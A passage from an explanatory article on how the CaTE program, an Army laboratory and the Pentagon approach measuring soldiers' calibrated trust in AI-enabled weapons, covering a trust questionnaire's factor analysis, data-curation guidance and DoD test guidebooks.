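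In the virtual environment, the researchers measured both how well soldiers performed and how much they relied on the equipment. Measuring calibration requires both, as the invented detector shows. Suppose an operator follows the detector on a share *a* of alerts in open ground and a share *b* in woodland, choosing at random within each terrain. Per 100 alerts in each terrain, the operator can expect 75 + 15*a* correct judgments in open ground and 75 − 15*b* in woodland. The total out of 200 is 150 + 15(*a* − *b*), which depends only on the difference between the two shares.

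If the questionnaire is good, soldiers who report more trust in the detector in open ground than in woodland should also follow it more there. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report comparing answers with behavior in this way, and they give no trust scores for any of the six events. They describe how they collected the data and say that collection and analysis were still under way.

The live-fire event came closest to an experiment on calibration. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups, each with a different level of drone success. If trust follows performance, the group whose drone succeeded most should trust it most. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

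The four-legged robot also failed. Six soldiers were supposed to fire it at static targets, but it malfunctioned, and only four managed to zero the weapon (adjust its aim) and complete a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones "an important data point" on trust. Soldiers who have watched a weapon break have good reason to trust it less. But the breakages could also make the groups harder to compare, because a soldier whose drone hit its targets and then broke has seen reasons both to trust it and to distrust it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to know what each soldier had seen before answering the last questionnaire.

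### The new questionnaire

Validated trust questionnaires already existed, including the short Trust of Automated Systems Test, but the Army researchers thought them too general for weapons. The validation samples were mostly civilians or young service members with little operational experience, and the questions did not cover soldiers' worries in battle, where an armed robot's mistake can kill members of their own unit.

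The objection is reasonable, but it is an argument rather than a finding. None of the six events involved real combat, so the new questionnaire has not been tested there either. The laboratory planned to use established questionnaires alongside its own questions, which would let it directly check whether the military questions predict soldiers' behavior any better, but the paper reports no such comparison.

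The laboratory wrote the new questions in consultation with a major and a sergeant first class at the US Military Academy at West Point. Many questions ask soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for tasks on which lives depend: staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, providing covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answered on scales from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and gave short written explanations.

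Comparing the robot with a person makes the questions concrete, since a squad leader often has to choose between them. But the answers then reflect the soldier's opinion of the person as well as of the robot. A soldier with an excellent partner may prefer that partner even to a robot that works very well.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis on answers from the 67 participants in the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment. Factor analysis looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in related ways, and treats each group as the sign of an underlying attitude, or factor. A loading measures how strongly a question is associated with a factor. The laboratory used the principal axis factoring method, which analyzes only the variation that questions share.

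If the questionnaire measured trust cleanly, its questions would form either one group or several groups that each made sense as a part of trust. The analysis extracted four factors. The first concerned whether the device works and follows the mission plan, the second whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compares with a soldier. All three could plausibly be parts of trust.

The researchers called the fourth factor "odd". It consisted of positive questions about trust that had negative loadings. The minus signs alone would not matter, because an analyst can reverse a factor's direction and turn all its loadings positive without changing the fit. The result would matter if soldiers who rated the device highly on the other factors tended to score low on the questions about trust itself. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not publish the loadings, so readers cannot check whether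 this happened.

They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They partly blamed confusing questions and double-barreled ones, which ask two things at once. An invented example is "The drone finds targets quickly and never endangers my squad". A soldier who agrees with only half of that statement has no good answer. The small sample may also have contributed, since factor analysis generally needs a few hundred respondents to give stable results.

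The laboratory planned to use these weaknesses to improve later versions. Reporting them was useful to other testers, who might otherwise have adopted the questionnaire because soldiers had helped write it.

The recordings may prove more valuable than this first set of questions. Researchers spent a month with soldiers around the force-on-force exercise, starting before the soldiers had any training on the new equipment. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, clipped body cameras to operators, and filmed the soldiers planning, fighting and reviewing their missions. They used grounded theory, building an explanation from what they observed instead of starting with a hypothesis. Such recordings could show whether an operator who claimed to trust the drone kept checking its work.

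The laboratory was still processing this material when it published in 2025. Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that future funding for CaTE "will support" a full interpretation of the data, but there is no public confirmation that this money arrived.

### The guidebook on autonomous weapons

Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote the SEI's April 2025 guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, meaning software that learns from examples. The guidebook recommends ways to develop and test these weapons, with an emphasis on "system trustworthiness and operator trust", according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an online research log's notes on the SEI's catalog entry.

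Autonomous weapons make calibration harder in one respect. A person using the hypothetical detector can accept or reject each alert, but a single decision to activate a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself may cover many attacks. The operator therefore has to judge in advance whether the weapon suits the place and conditions, and may have no chance to correct a mistake when it engages a target.

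The guidebook probably could not have recommended a finished soldier questionnaire, because the Army laboratory was still revising its own that year.

### Preparing data for a trustworthy system

On August 20, 2025, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues released CaTE's guidance on data, which is for teams that design and build AI systems, especially their data scientists. They set out a core sequence of steps, with parallel paths where a team can choose between methods. For each step, they describe the strengths and weaknesses, what a team needs before starting, what the team should have at the end, and which open-source tools can do the work. They drew the steps from published research and did not test a new method.

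Three of the nine authors, Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, had already written about much of this material at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. They wrote *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with the SEI's support and thanked three of their later co-authors for reading drafts. Much of the CaTE guidance therefore probably came from that laboratory.

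In the 2024 paper, data curation begins after the data has been collected and labeled, and ends when the model has finished training. The paper calls a system trustworthy only if its developers have optimized it for the inputs it will meet in use, but does not present this as a complete definition. The condition leaves out the operator, whom Tate had included.

Data scientists seldom know enough about a battlefield to meet that condition on their own, so the paper lists twelve questions for them to discuss with experts in the field. Four concern the task and how people do it now. Five concern the data, such as what a missing value means or whether a sensor distorts its readings. The last three concern how the data differ from the conditions in which the system will work.

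The eleventh question is whether some inputs will be more or less common in use than in the data. Suppose the hypothetical detector's developers have 1,000 labeled images, half from open ground and half from woodland. The detector is 90 percent accurate in open ground and 60 percent accurate in woodland, so its overall accuracy is 75 percent, the same as the operator's. An infantry officer then tells the developers that 80 percent of the unit's alerts will come from woodland.

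The developers can correct the mix with rejection sampling, one of the methods that Clemens-Sewall and colleagues recommend. For each terrain, they divide its expected share in use by its share in the data. This gives 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for woodland and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for open ground. They then divide both results by the larger one to get the chance of keeping each image, which is 1 for woodland and 0.25 for open ground. They keep all 500 woodland images and about 125 from open ground. On this set the detector scores 66 percent, nine points below the operator.

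The result depends on the accuracy of the officer's estimate. If 30 percent of the alerts turned out to come from woodland, the detector would score 81 percent and outperform the operator. The paper therefore refers developers to the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a method in which experts state how uncertain they are as well as what they expect.

Reweighting cannot supply conditions that are missing from the data. In the paper's example, developers are building a system for use in the Arctic but have only images from tropical seas. They can measure its performance on ice-free water, but not on water with sea ice. For military systems, secrecy may also keep developers from learning where a system will be used, and an enemy can change the conditions on purpose.

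An operator would still not know from a corrected average when to rely on the detector. The ninth question helps because it is about the dimensions along which users need reliable performance. The paper takes standards from research on fairness between groups of people and applies them to things such as types of ship. Under one standard, called equal opportunity, a system that identifies a ship's country of origin must be right equally often for military and civilian ships. If the developers applied that standard to terrain, they would see that the detector fails it, and could gather more woodland images or warn its users.

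Another standard in the paper, demographic parity, suits this work less well. It requires the system to predict each country equally often for both types of ship, regardless of which countries the ships actually belong to. If a country has many merchant ships and few warships, a perfectly accurate system would fail this standard.

### Whether the missing standards now exist

In April 2024, Carnegie Mellon University noted the lack of standards for testing calibrated trust. OUSD(R&E) has since issued two long guidebooks through its office for developmental testing, which is done while a system is in development.

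The first, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, came out in February 2025. It is written for government test teams, on the premise that they can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. A model's output can be unpredictable and can change sharply after a small change in the input, and developers often revise the system faster than testers can generalize from their results. The guidebook recommends bringing testers in early, as Tate and Sablon had wanted. It lists calibrated trust among a few areas where testing "will be critical" to avoid costly rework.

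That makes calibrated trust part of the Pentagon's general advice on testing. Listing it as something to test does not give test teams a way to measure it, however, and the guidebook describes itself as an initial release that will need updating.

The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. Its executive summary gives the clearest official answer to the question of standards. The difficulties it lists for testers include models and measures of human-autonomy teaming that are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Trust is only one part of teaming, but a well-established measure of soldiers' trust would have filled much of that gap.

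The September guidebook has more on the machine, with sections on assurance cases, on live, virtual and constructive testing, and on testing after the military has accepted a system, a stage that CaTE's five tasks largely left out. It also has a section on measuring the performance of human-autonomy teams. The guidebook is advisory and states that it is not a directive.

Its scope excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The invented detector, which only alerts a person, would not be covered, though the February guidebook would apply. But an operator's calibration may matter most with a decision aid, because the operator decides what to do about every alert.

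Neither guidebook mentions CaTE in its executive summary or table of contents. The February guidebook predates all three of the center's 2025 publications, so it could have drawn on the center's work only through drafts or conversations. The September guidebook could have drawn on the SEI's guidebook, published five months earlier, but their shared subject and sponsor do not establish that it did.

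The same testing office has also supported work on checklists. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) presents one for the detailed requirements that a program office writes for an AI system's developers. It is used to assess how rigorous those requirements are and how they will make the system more trustworthy. Reviewers can use a checklist like this to find that a program office never required a warning at the tree line, but not to determine whether soldiers heed the warning.

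By late 2025, test teams had official advice on gathering evidence about the machine and several published trust questionnaires, but no agreed way to show that a soldier's trust was well calibrated. The Army laboratory had the data to start developing one, particularly the records of reliance from its virtual environment. CaTE's latest known publication is the data guidance of August 2025.
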